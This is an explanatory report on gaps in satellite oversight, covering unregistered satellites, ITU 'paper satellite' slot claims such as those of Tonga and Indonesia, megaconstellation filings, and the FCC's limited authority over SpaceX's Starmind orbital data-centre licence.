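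EJIL Blog argues that New Skies procured the launches by ordering the satellites, and cites a Lockheed Martin press release describing NSS-6 as built "for New Skies". The Dutch claim to jurisdiction is also hard to reconcile with the treaty. Article VIII gives jurisdiction to the state whose registry lists the object, and the Netherlands had just denied being the State of registry.

It is unclear whether France or the United States ever told the UN about these two satellites specifically. Under its general practice, France would not have reported them. According to EJIL Blog, the United States was unlikely to register satellites with such a weak US connection.

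The Netherlands continued to supply information voluntarily. In 2011 it reported that another New Skies satellite had moved (United Nations, *Note verbale dated 2011/04/21 from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands*, 2011). In April 2024 it reported that NSS-7 had moved from the geostationary ring to a higher orbit that January (United Nations, *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities*, 2024). By then NSS-7 was in the national part of the Dutch registry, but the Dutch form still had "No" under "United Nations registered".

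NSS-7 therefore spent almost 22 years in orbit without a UN registration, although its location and owner were well known. This probably made little difference day to day, since anyone with a complaint could approach the Dutch government. A claim for damage would have been harder because the Netherlands had already denied being a launching State, so the claimant would have had to turn to France and perhaps the United States.

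The general rule on sales is awkward for both governments. Exarchou and colleagues explain that a buyer's state that took no part in the launch cannot later become a launching State, and so cannot become the State of registry. It must still supervise the new owner. The original launching States remain liable for a satellite they may no longer control. If the seller's state revoked the satellite's licence, it could not enforce the decision against an owner abroad.

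Exarchou and colleagues call this result absurd and suggest tying registration and liability to actual control of the satellite. They compare this to how Britain uses ownership to decide the nationality of ships. But the present rule protects victims. If liability moved with ownership, a company could sell a failing satellite to a buyer in a country that could not pay, and the state that launched it would owe nothing.

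Belgium's 2005 space law forbids operators from transferring control of a satellite without a minister's permission. This lets Belgium block a sale that would leave it liable for a satellite run by a foreign company it does not trust. Exarchou and colleagues warn that such rules could slow the trade in second-hand satellites.

States have sometimes transferred a satellite's registration when the treaty seems not to allow it. A Swedish buyer acquired the British satellite Marcopolo 1 in orbit and renamed it Sirius 1, and the registration moved from Britain to Sweden in 1999. Sweden apparently had no part in the launch, so on a strict reading of the treaty it could not have become the State of registry. In 2023 the chair of a UN working group was still asking whether existing law provides any basis for such transfers. Two governments can evidently arrange a transfer if both are willing, but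 this does not help when neither wants the satellite.

### Hosted payloads

A hosted payload can involve more states than a sale, because its owner, its operator and the owner of the satellite carrying it may be in three different countries. For example, a German company might own an instrument that a Luxembourg company operates on a US company's satellite, which India launched and the United States registered.

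A space object includes its component parts, so the simplest reading is that the instrument is part of the US satellite and the United States has jurisdiction and control over both. If the instrument survived re-entry and landed in Brazil, Article VIII would require Brazil to return it to the United States, even though a German company owned it.

Germany and Luxembourg would still have to authorize and supervise their own companies, but would not have jurisdiction over the equipment those companies owned and operated. Germany might also be a launching State if its company had paid for part of the launch, but this depends on how the same dispute about private purchases is resolved.

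States can register attached equipment separately, as they have with modules of the International Space Station. The Soviet Union made separate entries for three satellites, Kosmos 1916, 1917 and 1918, that had failed to separate from one another. But the Registration Convention does not clearly require separate registration, so a hosted payload may have no entry of its own.

The Convention also allows launching States to agree on who will have jurisdiction and control over an object. Such an agreement could settle this for a hosted payload, but the Convention does not require the States to publish it. Someone reading the UN Register might therefore see a single US satellite and no mention of the German owner or the operator in Luxembourg.

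### Whether operators can choose a lenient state

Satellite operators have some freedom to register their satellites in a foreign country with light rules, as shipowners often do under a "flag of convenience". The Registration Convention lets each State of registry decide what its registry contains and the conditions under which it is kept, and the Outer Space Treaty requires authorization but sets no minimum standard for it.

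An operator could set up a subsidiary in a lenient state and have the subsidiary buy the launch. On the broad reading of "procure", the purchase would make that state a launching State, so it could register the satellite. This reading would have put New Skies' satellites on a registry, but it would also make it easier for operators to choose a lenient state's registry.

There is some evidence that a satellite can have one kind of paperwork without another, or have paperwork from a state other than its operator's. The Bulgarian government enters "N/A" under national authorization for seven of the satellites in its register, so an entry in a national registry does not prove that a satellite was licensed. A US company owned and operated the two Latinsat satellites launched in 2002, but their ITU filing was part of an Argentine network, and McDowell counted both as unregistered with the UN. Neither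 example shows that an operator chose a state for its lax rules, and the Latinsat arrangement may have had ordinary commercial reasons.

The comparison with shipping fails on liability. A state does not normally have to pay for damage caused by a private ship flying its flag, but a launching State is liable for damage caused by its satellites, and the Liability Convention sets no upper limit on compensation. Registering a careless operator's satellites for a small fee would therefore be a bad deal for a government that expected ever to receive a claim. The operator's home state may also have to supervise the operator under Article VI.

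Operators that want customers in large countries also have to satisfy regulators there. The FCC's *Attachment to Grant* (2011) concerns New Skies' access to the US market and applies a US rule on retiring satellites safely. The oxidizer tank on New Skies' satellite had been sealed before the rule existed. To comply, the company would have had to retrieve the satellite or send a servicing mission, which the FCC considered impracticable. A regulator can still withhold access to its market, but it can do little about equipment already in orbit.

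A lenient state is therefore probably of limited use to a company that sells services to the public in the United States or Europe. It would be more useful to an operator that has few customers, or whose customers do not care where the satellite is licensed.

### Kosmos 954 and satellites that no state accepts

The main test of liability came in January 1978, when Kosmos 954, a Soviet military satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. According to LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, this was the only case up to 2005 in which states had applied the Convention's liability rules. Canada claimed about C$6 million for finding and clearing up the debris. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without admitting liability.

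Responsibility could hardly have been easier to establish, because the satellite, the rocket and the launch site were all Soviet. The debris also fell on land, where liability is absolute. Canada still waited three years and received half of what it had claimed. One difficulty was that the Convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, and does not mention the cost of searching for debris. The case is fairly good evidence that a state will pay something when it cannot deny that a satellite was its own, but it does not show what would happen if several launching States each blamed the others.

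The 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and a dead Russian satellite would have been a better test of the rules for damage in space, but neither the United States nor Russia is known to have made a claim. A Russian rocket had launched Iridium 33, so Russia was arguably a launching State of both satellites.

If diplomats cannot settle a claim within a year, either side can ask for a three-member Claims Commission. Each side chooses one member, and the two sides choose the third together. The commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be. Otherwise it is a recommendation, which they must consider "in good faith".

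When no state accepts responsibility for an object, the treaties mainly help with identifying it. A state that has suffered damage, or that faces an object that may be hazardous, can ask other states to help identify it, and those with tracking facilities must respond "to the greatest extent feasible". The one-year limit for bringing a claim starts only when the victim has identified the liable state, or could reasonably have done so.

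The treaties do not name a default State of registry or provide a way to choose one if the launching States cannot agree. A Claims Commission might have to decide whether a state was a launching State, but only as part of a claim for damage. There is no international fund for victims and no authority that can take charge of an unclaimed satellite.

A victim can usually still claim compensation from the state that provided the launch site, as long as trackers can trace the object to a launch. Jurisdiction has no similar fallback. If an unregistered satellite had caused no damage but a government was worried about what it was doing, the launch state could admit liability for any future damage and still correctly point out that the satellite was not on its registry.

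## Disputed claims to orbital slots

The ITU's files contain many formal claims by states to frequencies and orbits for satellites that nobody has built. Such cases are the reverse of unregistered satellites, which exist but which no state has formally accepted as its own. Governments that file later still have to work around the claims for unbuilt satellites. Governments and companies have disputed these claims since about 1990, mostly over positions on the geostationary ring.

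### From a filing to a register entry

According to Roberts in *A Lost Connection*, each state keeps the authority to put a satellite into orbit and choose its frequencies. The ITU helps states avoid conflicts but does not hand out orbital slots. A company that wants a slot therefore needs a government to file for it, negotiate with earlier filers and bring the frequencies into use within seven years. In the negotiations, governments may agree, for example, to use different frequencies or aim their antennas at different regions. If no conflict remains, the Radiocommunication Bureau adds the frequencies to the Master Register, sometimes before the satellite has launched. The frequencies count as brought into use only after a satellite able to use them has stayed at the claimed position for 90 days in a row.

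ITU members did not agree on a definition of this last requirement, "bringing into use", until 2012, according to Galeriu's *"Paper Satellites" and the Free Use of Outer Space* (2018).

Seven years can be too little time to get a satellite into a claimed slot, even for a real project. Forrester (2019), in *ITU rules causing problems for Indonesia*, reports that Indonesia applied for a slot at 113° East in August 2012, so it needed a working satellite there by August 2019. It signed a contract for the satellite only in May 2017, and work reportedly did not begin until October 2018.

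Once a government has a satellite in place, it can keep the claim almost indefinitely. Roberts explains that a registration lasts for the lifetime the operator states, which tends to be long. Operators can also replace satellites as they wear out, or file again for the same position for a later period.

### Why early filing pays

Geostationary slots are scarce because of radio interference rather than a lack of room. Operators can keep a satellite within about a tenth of a degree of its assigned position, and Roberts calculates that 1,800 satellites could share the orbit without endangering one another. But ground antennas have trouble separating two satellites on the same frequencies unless the satellites are about 2 degrees (roughly 1,470 km) apart. That leaves 180 slots for satellites serving the same region on the same frequencies, and many of these slots are over open ocean.

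When two governments want the same slot and cannot agree, the ITU sides with the one that published its claim first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elbowing for a Piece of Space*. A later applicant can still file, but it must satisfy the earlier one, which can ask for concessions.

Filing early is also cheap. The ITU charged nothing until the late 1990s, and Galeriu puts the 2017 fees at between hundreds and tens of thousands of euros. A good slot over the Pacific was expected to rent for about $2 million a year in the early 1990s. A government unsure whether it will ever need a slot therefore does best to claim it anyway. Companies also know that claims far outnumber positions, so they file for extra slots to be sure of getting enough.

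In ITU's *Scrambling for Space in Space* (2002), Robert Jones, then head of the Radiocommunication Bureau, called this overfiling "completely economically rational". The Bureau had 1,200 satellites awaiting coordination and was receiving 400 to 500 requests a year, so its backlog was two to three years' work.

Paper satellites make more work for everyone who files after them, because a company with a satellite under construction may have to negotiate over interference with one that will never transmit. Roberts writes that the coordination needed among conflicting claims rises exponentially with their number. If each claimant has to settle with every other, the work probably grows closer to the square of the number of claims, since ten conflicting claims make 45 pairs and twenty make 190.

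### Tonga's sixteen slots

The best-known overfiling case involved Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with little more than 100,000 people and no satellites. The idea came from Mats Nilson, an American and former chief strategic planner at Intelsat, a satellite cooperative owned by more than a hundred governments. In 1985 the FCC had withdrawn permission for a company of his to use two slots because the company lacked the capital to build satellites. The ITU did not ask states for proof of funds, as van Fossen (1999) points out in *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture*.

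Nilson persuaded Tonga's king to file for orbital slots. A new company, Tongasat, became the kingdom's exclusive agent, and the king's daughter was its largest shareholder. On 23 March 1990 Tonga claimed sixteen unoccupied slots that could link Asia, the Pacific and the United States. These made up almost 9% of the 180 slots on the geostationary ring.

Intelsat objected that Tonga could not use so many slots and was trying to corner the market. Colombia argued that Tonga was in effect claiming ownership of a resource that all states share. Tonga never denied that it planned to lease the slots. Intelsat had its own interest, since it had neglected to claim these positions itself, apparently because it expected no competition.

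In June 1991 Tonga agreed to keep six slots and give up the rest. It soon added three more, which made it the sixth-largest holder of approved claims. Some in the industry welcomed the outcome as a victory for small countries that could not afford satellites. Critics replied that trading slots would raise costs for developing countries that sought slots later, whereas rich countries had already obtained most of theirs for free. Galeriu concludes that Tonga broke no explicit rule, although many thought it had violated the spirit of space law. The settlement cut the number of claims but did not stop governments from claiming slots to rent them out.

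Tonga earned money even from a slot that had never been used. In July 1994 China placed the satellite Apstar 1 at 131° East, one degree from a Japanese satellite and one degree from a satellite in a Tongan slot. After Japan and Tonga protested, China agreed to move Apstar 1 to 138° East, another Tongan slot, which its tenant had never used. Apstar 1's owners then began paying Tonga.

### Two satellites at 134° East

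A more serious clash began in 1992, when the Indonesian company Pasifik Satelit Nusantara moved the ageing satellite Palapa B1 into Tonga's vacant slot at 134° East. Rimsat, a small company from Fort Wayne, Indiana, had leased the slot from Tongasat, and in August 1993 Rimsat moved in a second-hand Russian satellite, Gorizont 17. The two satellites used the same frequencies and served the same area, so if both had transmitted, each would have drowned out the other's signals. They were unlikely to collide, because a slot is hundreds of kilometres wide.

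The ITU had approved Tonga's claim, but Indonesia had a working satellite, Palapa B1, in the slot first. Tonga threatened to move a satellite into an Indonesian slot and jam the country's communications. The two governments met in Geneva in October 1993 and agreed to share the slot for the rest of Palapa B1's life, which they expected to be five or six months.

Tonga and Indonesia soon disagreed about how long they had agreed to share the slot. Tonga maintained that the sharing was to end in October 1995, while Indonesia maintained that it had no end date. In 1996 Tonga alleged that a transmitter on Sumatra was jamming satellites in the slot. Indonesia denied such accusations, according to Galeriu. Two satellites on the same frequencies can disrupt each other unintentionally, so lost signals alone would not have proved deliberate jamming.

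Talks between Tonga and Indonesia in Sydney in February 1997 ended acrimoniously. Van Fossen reports that after further proceedings in Geneva, the two sides adjusted their satellites so that both could stay. Tonga's earlier claim had given it a strong bargaining position, but about five years after Indonesia moved into the slot, Tonga still did not have it to itself.

Rimsat fell behind on its payments, and in September 1995 the Russian organisations that controlled its two remaining satellites from the ground took them over, ignoring a US court judgment against the seizure. Tonga kept its claims and signed an agreement the following month with the satellites' new operator, the Moscow-based organisation Intersputnik.

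### Indonesia's borrowed satellite at 123° East

Twenty years later, Indonesia was itself trying to hold an empty slot against a rival. Its satellite Garuda-1 failed in 2015, leaving 123° East vacant. Indonesia held rights there in the L band, frequencies between 1 and 2 GHz that suit mobile communication. According to *How Indonesia is losing strategic satellite orbital slot* (Nugraha, 2020), a government has three years to fill a vacated slot, so Indonesia had until about 2018.

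Indonesia had no replacement ready, so it leased Artemis from Avanti, a British company, which moved the satellite from a position over central Africa to 123° East. Liability for any collision on the way stayed with Artemis's launching States. Artemis occupied the slot from December 2016 to November 2017. By then Indonesia had stopped paying the rent, as Space Intel Report later noted, and the dispute went to arbitration in London. When Artemis left the slot, the three-year limit started again, giving Indonesia a new deadline of November 2020.

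Borrowing a satellite for eleven months had therefore extended the claim by about two years. The rule requires only that some satellite able to use the frequencies is at the claimed position, so it did not matter that Artemis belonged to a foreign company, had previously served another continent and had no connection with the Garuda programme. The ITU listed the network as GARUDA-2, a name that did not show which satellite was there.

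In 2019 Indonesia requested four more years, until November 2024, from the Radio Regulations Board, a twelve-member panel that rules on disputed filings. Indonesia claimed "force majeure", meaning events beyond its control. The United Arab Emirates, acting for its satellite company Yahsat, asked the board to reject this claim, according to de Selding's *Indonesia had to expect UK (Inmarsat) or UAE (Yahsat) opposition to its L-band bid*.

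ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 82nd Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2019) records the board's October decision. The board expressed sympathy and accepted that replacement L-band satellites were hard to find. Indonesia had also invoked a provision of the ITU's constitution on the special needs of developing countries. But the board could extend a deadline only for force majeure or for "co-passenger delay", when another satellite on the same rocket is late, so it concluded that it had no authority to grant Indonesia's request. At the same meeting, it gave Russia ten more months for a different slot because a co-passenger had caused the delay.

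Indonesia had already taken the same request to the 2019 World Radiocommunication Conference, which opened soon after the board met. ITU member states revise the Radio Regulations at these conferences every few years. Arrnold Djiwatampu, a member of the Indonesian delegation, says the delegation gathered votes by offering other countries support on their own requests. Yahsat had filed for the same position, which he considered unusual because new applicants generally choose a slot a degree or so away. He writes that Yahsat first demanded protection for its own network while offering none to Indonesia's, and softened its position only after the conference had approved another of Indonesia's requests.

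After the Emirates' objection was settled, the conference granted the extension to 1 November 2024. Djiwatampu's view of Yahsat's motives is partisan, but the satellite operator MEASAT (2020) also lists the extension among the conference's decisions. The extension allowed Indonesia to leave the slot empty for seven years after Artemis without losing its claim. It is unclear whether Indonesia filled the slot in time.

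### How the ITU checks and cancels claims

Indonesia acknowledged that its slot was empty, but governments sometimes report a satellite in place when others doubt that it exists, and the ITU is reluctant to contradict them. Iran registered two networks named Zohreh, one at 34° East and one at 26° East. The ITU had no proof of a launch within the seven-year limit for the network at 34° East. According to Galeriu, the board avoided accusing Iran of a false report and instead relied on a rule limiting suspensions to two years. It announced the claim's deletion in July 2011, then gave Iran a conditional reprieve, and removed the claim in 2012.

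Iran had told the ITU that its frequencies at 26° East were in use. The board had no proof that the satellite existed and suspected that a series of other satellites had been using the position. France, next in line for the slot, argued that Iran had lost its rights. The board left Iran's claim in the Master Register and told Iran, France and Saudi Arabia to coordinate, which took them another two years. France used half of the frequencies, and Iran and Saudi Arabia had to coordinate over the rest.

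A tracking catalogue could have shown which satellites had stopped at 26° East and when, but not which frequencies they could use or whose filing they were there to support. The ITU also has difficulty establishing these facts. In October 2019 the board asked the Bureau to explain to governments how it checks claims, including its "current capabilities to verify the frequency bands on-board satellites".

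The ITU can still remove many unused claims when it checks them. In 2009 it asked governments to give up frequencies they were not using and announced that it would enforce their removal. Governments and the ITU removed 145 networks from the Register, or 45% of those investigated, which implies that about 320 were investigated. The sample was probably not random, so the share of unused claims in the whole Register may have been lower.

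The ITU board continues to take up such cases. Papers for a 2025 meeting list requests to cancel a network at 3° West and another called CANYVAL-C. Papers for the next meeting list two networks at 113° West, and those for the first meeting of 2026 list KSU_CUBESAT. The board presumably sees mainly cases in which the government concerned has not agreed to a cancellation.

Member states can also overrule the board. China appealed a 2019 decision on three AsiaSat networks, but the board refused to reconsider because China had offered no new information. The conference then accepted China's request, according to MEASAT.

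Other measures are meant to discourage paper satellites at the time of filing. Since 1997, governments filing in some frequency bands have had to name the manufacturer and launch company for planned satellites. ITU members introduced fees on a sliding scale in 1998, and the ITU can cancel a filing if the government does not pay. The ITU's *Minutes of the 82nd meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2019) record one such cancellation. But rich companies can easily afford the fees. The ITU introduced extra charges for the largest constellation filings in July 2019, and within about three months SpaceX had submitted 20 filings big enough to incur them.

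The ITU cannot act against the satellite itself. If it cancels a claim, the operator loses its priority over later applicants, but the satellite stays in orbit and can keep transmitting. Roberts mentions that a small number of satellites operate without any ITU registration. One state can force another into binding arbitration only if both have signed an optional protocol.

The ITU depends on national regulators such as the FCC to make operators comply. Commercial operators also have a strong incentive to cooperate, since neither Rimsat nor its Indonesian rival could have sold a service from 134° East if both had transmitted at once. This incentive would be much weaker for an operator that rarely transmits or does not mind disrupting others.

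### Filings for more than a million satellites

Governments now make their largest claims for constellations in low Earth orbit. *One million (paper) satellites* (Falle, Wright and colleagues, 2023) examined every filing for ten or more satellites that the ITU received from 2017 to 2022. After trying to exclude repeated filings for the same satellites, it counted more than 300 constellations with over a million satellites in total. More than 90 constellations had over 1,000 satellites, and eight had over 10,000.

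The count comes from the ITU's database of filings "as received", so it measures what governments have asked for rather than what the Bureau has approved. Falle and colleagues expect that many of the satellites will never fly, because some projects run out of money and some companies may file for more than they intend to launch in order to attract investors or sell the rights. In *Over the past six years, governments proposed launching more than 1 million satellites* (2023), Wright and Falle mention a Canadian company that had launched about two dozen CubeSats and then announced plans for 100,000 more.

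These are some of the largest filings:

| Constellation | Filed by | Date | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinnamon-937 | Rwanda | September 2021 | 337,320 |
| Semaphore-C | France | June 2023 | 116,640 |
| CTC-1 | China | December 2025 | 96,714 |
| CTC-2 | China | December 2025 | 96,714 |

Media reports linked Rwanda's filing to E-Space, a company registered in France. France later filed Semaphore-C for the same company, so the real size of E-Space's plans is unclear. Other companies have filed through several governments at once: SpaceX through Norway, Germany and the United States, and OneWeb through Britain, France and Mexico. Fleet Space, an Australian company, filed through Solomon Islands.

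Falle and colleagues warn that companies may be choosing to file through governments that charge low fees or ask few questions, though they do not accuse these countries of bad faith. The government named in a filing may therefore have little to do with building or running the satellites, as was true of Tonga. Companies also split constellations into several filings. SpaceX split its second-generation Starlink network into about 22, making it harder for the ITU to work out how much interference the whole network would cause.

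In 2019 ITU members adopted deployment milestones, which require operators to launch set portions of a constellation by set dates. National regulators apply milestones too. Under its FCC licence, for example, Amazon had to have half of its constellation in orbit and working by July 2026 or risk losing some of its rights. Falle and colleagues doubt that the ITU milestones have deterred speculation, because governments filed for more than 900,000 satellites between the milestones' adoption and the end of 2022. This is fairly strong evidence that the milestones do not discourage filing. They may still help to remove claims later, since operators have years after filing before they can miss a deadline.

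China's filings of December 2025 suggest that the incentive to file early has not weakened. In the last week of that month, China filed for about 203,000 satellites, nearly all of them in two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2. In August 2024 its filings had covered just over 51,300 satellites, according to a Beijing district government quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Rwanda's constellation was larger than CTC-1 and CTC-2 combined, although CGTN called those two the largest on record.

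The institute behind CTC-1 and CTC-2 had existed for only days. Hill reports in *No more room in space?* that it was registered on 30 December and had no website, though its members include universities and companies. ISS Tracker's *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites* notes that China had already submitted a detailed coordination request for CTC-1, so at least that filing was more than a bare outline.

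Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, argues that the filing is too large to be a plan for the near future. At the 2025 worldwide rate of about 4,200 satellites a year, launching 203,000 would take 48 years. Launch rates will probably rise, but they would have to rise enormously for China to fill these orbits within the ITU's time limits. Even larger proposals exist outside the ITU's files. In January 2026 SpaceX applied for permission to launch up to a million satellites as an orbital data centre, according to Scientific American's *It’s time to speak out against the unchecked growth of satellite megaconstellations*.

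Falle and colleagues suggest higher fees for large filings, limits on the size of constellations, or deposits that operators get back after removing their satellites from orbit. Wright and Falle, in *One million paper satellites*, expect that ITU members could adopt such changes at their 2027 conference at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2031.

The UN Register is missing about 15% of the satellites that states have launched, while the ITU's files include many that do not exist. The million satellites that Falle and colleagues counted in those files are more than fifty times the number working today. A filing is therefore very weak evidence that a satellite exists. Even when a satellite is in the claimed position, it may be borrowed, as Artemis was at 123° East.

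## What a radio licence covers when the payload is a computer

On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved Starmind, a constellation of up to a million satellites that SpaceX plans to use for artificial intelligence and other computing. It was the first US licence for a constellation of data centres in space. The FCC regulates radio, and it assessed the satellites' radio use and their plan for limiting debris. No US agency licenses computing in orbit as such, although other agencies can stop some satellites for other reasons.

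### Why a radio regulator decides

The Communications Act of 1934 forbids anyone under US jurisdiction to transmit "energy or communications or signals by radio" without an FCC licence. Nearly every satellite uses radio to receive commands and report its condition, so nearly every US commercial satellite needs a licence. Foreign companies also need the FCC's consent to use ground stations in the United States or serve customers there (Randolph 2026, *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers*).

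The FCC added debris rules to these licences in 2004. It reasoned that debris could make satellites more expensive and less reliable, and that Congress had told it to encourage "the larger and more effective use of radio". An applicant must therefore explain how its satellite will avoid collisions and leave orbit.

The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026), a decision on a different satellite that July, shows how these rules work. An applicant may assume that a satellite able to manoeuvre effectively has zero risk of hitting a large object. A satellite in low orbit must come down within five years of the end of its mission, and the risk that surviving pieces injure or kill someone must be below 1 in 10,000.

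These limits apply to each satellite separately. In 2020 the FCC asked for comments on the combined collision risk of large constellations, but by July 2026 it had not adopted a rule on it. If a million satellites each just met the casualty limit, their re-entries would be expected to cause about 100 casualties. SpaceX's satellites may be much safer than the limit requires, but a per-satellite limit does little to restrict the total risk from a constellation of this size.

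### The mirror ruling

The July decision concerned Eärendil-1, a test satellite from the Californian start-up Reflect Orbital. It is meant to unfold an 18-metre steerable mirror and reflect sunlight onto chosen places at night. The American Astronomical Society (AAS) petitioned the FCC to refuse the licence, and more than 1,800 people wrote in. Most objections were about the mirror rather than the radio.

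The FCC granted the licence and held that the mirror was outside its authority, except where it might affect interference or debris. It wrote that its licensing power "does not inherently extend to all activities that a spacecraft conducts in space". This is a little odd, because the licence covers the radio commands that unfold and steer the mirror. The FCC decided that permitting the commands did not make it responsible for their effects. In a later passage on the environment, which The Space Review quotes, the agency called the mirror's operation "too attenuated" from its approval of radio use.

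The FCC relied on court decisions that stop it from treating the "public interest" as a general power to regulate. In one, from 2005, a federal appeals court held that the FCC's power over broadcasting did not let it dictate the internal design of digital television receivers. The FCC also cited *Loper Bright*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

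A computing payload, meaning processors that do more than run the satellite, seems even further from the FCC's authority than a mirror, because a mirror sends light to the ground, while a processor's only effects outside the satellite may be heat and the data it sends. The television case also fits a computer fairly well, since both involve what a device does with a signal after receiving it.

The ruling may not be final, because the FCC's Space Bureau made it rather than the commissioners. SatNews' *DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval* (2026) reports that four groups asked the full Commission in August to reverse it. The bureau had also said that a single test satellite was unlikely to cause the alleged harms, even if the agency had authority over the mirror.

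### What the Starmind licence requires

SpaceX asked to use orbits between 500 and 2,000 km, according to the FCC's public notice of the application, but the Space Bureau's order (DA 26-1273) allows six groups of orbits between 500 and 1,002 km. Optical (laser) links will carry most of the data. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX may use two radio bands, 18.8–19.3 GHz to the ground and 28.6–29.1 GHz from it, but only for backup and emergency control. SpaceX must accept interference from other operators, and if one of its transmissions causes them documented harmful interference, it must stop that transmission until it has fixed the problem.

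The licence covers radios that should rarely be in use, because customers' work will normally reach the computers by laser. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* says the link to Earth will run through Starlink, which has its own radio licences.

Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists four deadlines. The last column below is calculated from them.

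| Deadline | Satellites required | Average added per year since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | about 50,000 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | about 133,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

SpaceX can keep the licence for seven years without launching anything, but would then have to launch satellites at a rate that looks unachievable today. The whole world launched about 4,200 working satellites in 2025. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* reports that missing the deadlines would invalidate the authorization.

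Altitude is a tighter limit for now. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km. To go higher, the company must apply to modify the licence and submit a final debris plan. The FCC also put off deciding whether SpaceX may leave dead satellites in high orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun. Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, points out that SpaceX's own layout puts nearly all the satellites above 600 km, so under the present approval it can launch far fewer than the headline million. Canales used to work for Viasat, one of the companies that opposed the application.

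Reflect Orbital had to post a surety bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to launch its one satellite. Rules adopted since then require no bond for systems that the FCC licenses outside its usual rounds of competing applications. Starmind is one of these systems, so SpaceX posted no bond for its million satellites.

### Which objections the FCC set aside

Amazon's satellite company, Viasat and the AAS all petitioned against Starmind. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) lists collisions, satellites that fail before disposal and casualties on the ground among the concerns. The FCC considered these because they fall under its debris rules, and it found that the plan complied below 600 km. SpaceX's promises included testing satellites at lower altitudes before raising them.

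Smith reports that the FCC held that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. Canales adds that the agency declined to judge whether orbital data centres were commercially viable. It had already taken both positions in the mirror case.

SpaceX promised to coordinate with the National Science Foundation, and the FCC accepted that promise as an adequate answer to worries about optical telescopes, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars*. The AAS complained that the licence does not formally require SpaceX to coordinate. The FCC can make such commitments binding. The Eärendil-1 licence, for example, requires Reflect Orbital to keep the commitments in its application.

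New Atlas, CircleID and Smith describe conditions on orbits, radio, debris and deadlines, but none on what the satellites compute or for whom. One would expect this after the mirror ruling. If SpaceX used Starmind to train a model for a foreign government instead of answering questions for American customers, its radio licence would probably need no change.

An applicant could volunteer a limit on its computing, and the FCC might then treat exceeding that limit as a breach of the licence. But a company that did so could cite the mirror ruling in its defence and argue that the limit had nothing to do with radio.

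### Satellites that use only lasers

The ITU's Radio Regulations and the FCC's own rules define radio waves as those with frequencies below 3,000 GHz. Lasers are far above this limit. A wave's frequency is the speed of light divided by its wavelength, so for a common communications laser with a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres:

300,000,000 m/s ÷ 0.00000155 m ≈ 193,500,000,000,000 Hz, or roughly 193,500 GHz

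This is about 64 times the upper limit for radio. ITU members considered procedures for optical links at their 2012 conference and adopted none. The limit has a technical justification, since a laser beam is so narrow that it seldom disturbs anyone else's signal. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX told the FCC that its optical links posed no risk of interference and that radio would serve only as a limited backup.

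On the ordinary reading of the law, a satellite that communicated only by laser would need no FCC licence. The Act requires licences for transmission "by radio", and in 2026 the FCC described what it must authorize as "the transmitters and receivers that make up a space station". A laser-only satellite has no radio transmitters or receivers. This conclusion is an inference from the FCC's reasoning in the mirror ruling, which did not deal with such a satellite.

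The debris rules would also not apply, because they cover applicants for a radio licence. The owner would not have to show the FCC how the satellite would avoid collisions or when it would come down, and would have no frequencies to file with the ITU. The satellite would therefore be missing from two of the four records of what is in orbit, even though its owner had broken no radio rule.

The FCC could try to close this gap by changing its definition of "radio", since the Act requires licences for radio but sets no upper limit on frequency. But a court would no longer have to defer to the agency's definition. It would also be awkward for the FCC to claim authority over a beam of light just after disclaiming authority over a mirror.

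Few satellites are likely to go without radio, because it is a useful backup to lasers. A satellite must aim a laser precisely, which it cannot do if it is tumbling or has lost track of its position. A simple radio antenna covers a wide area and may still get through, which is why Starmind has one for emergencies. A company with expensive satellites would be foolish to give up this backup just to avoid an application that the FCC usually grants. An owner who badly wanted to avoid scrutiny, and could afford to lose some satellites, might decide otherwise.

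Such a satellite would still have to get its results to the ground. If it sent them by laser to another company's relay satellites, which then sent them down by radio, the FCC could act against the relay company. If it sent them by laser directly to a ground telescope, the FCC would lose even that leverage.

### Other US agencies with a say

*Not Just Science Fiction*, a Mondaq article for companies considering orbital data centres, says that these have no single regulator and may need approval from several agencies, depending on how they operate and what services they provide. Two of these approvals come closest to licensing the payload itself, which as a rule nobody does.

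Congress can regulate what a satellite's payload does, and it has done so for cameras. A private US satellite that takes images of the Earth needs a licence from the Commerce Department, which can, for national security reasons, restrict what the operator photographs and sells. A computing satellite needs this licence only if it also carries a camera or another sensor that observes the Earth.

The other check takes place before launch. US law requires the Department of Transportation to check that a payload has the licences it needs. If it needs none, the department can still stop the launch on grounds of safety, national security or foreign policy. A satellite with only lasers would therefore still receive some scrutiny before leaving a US launch site. But the department decides once, before launch, and has no continuing control over the software that the owner later runs. The check would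 also not normally cover a US company's satellite launched on a foreign government's rocket, as Swarm's first satellites were.

### Applications and rules still pending

The FCC has accepted three further applications for orbital data centres, for about 88,000, 51,600 and 100,000 satellites. It had not approved any of them when it licensed Starmind. Smith cites a Secure World Foundation list of nine companies planning such systems. Five are American and will need FCC approval for their radio links.

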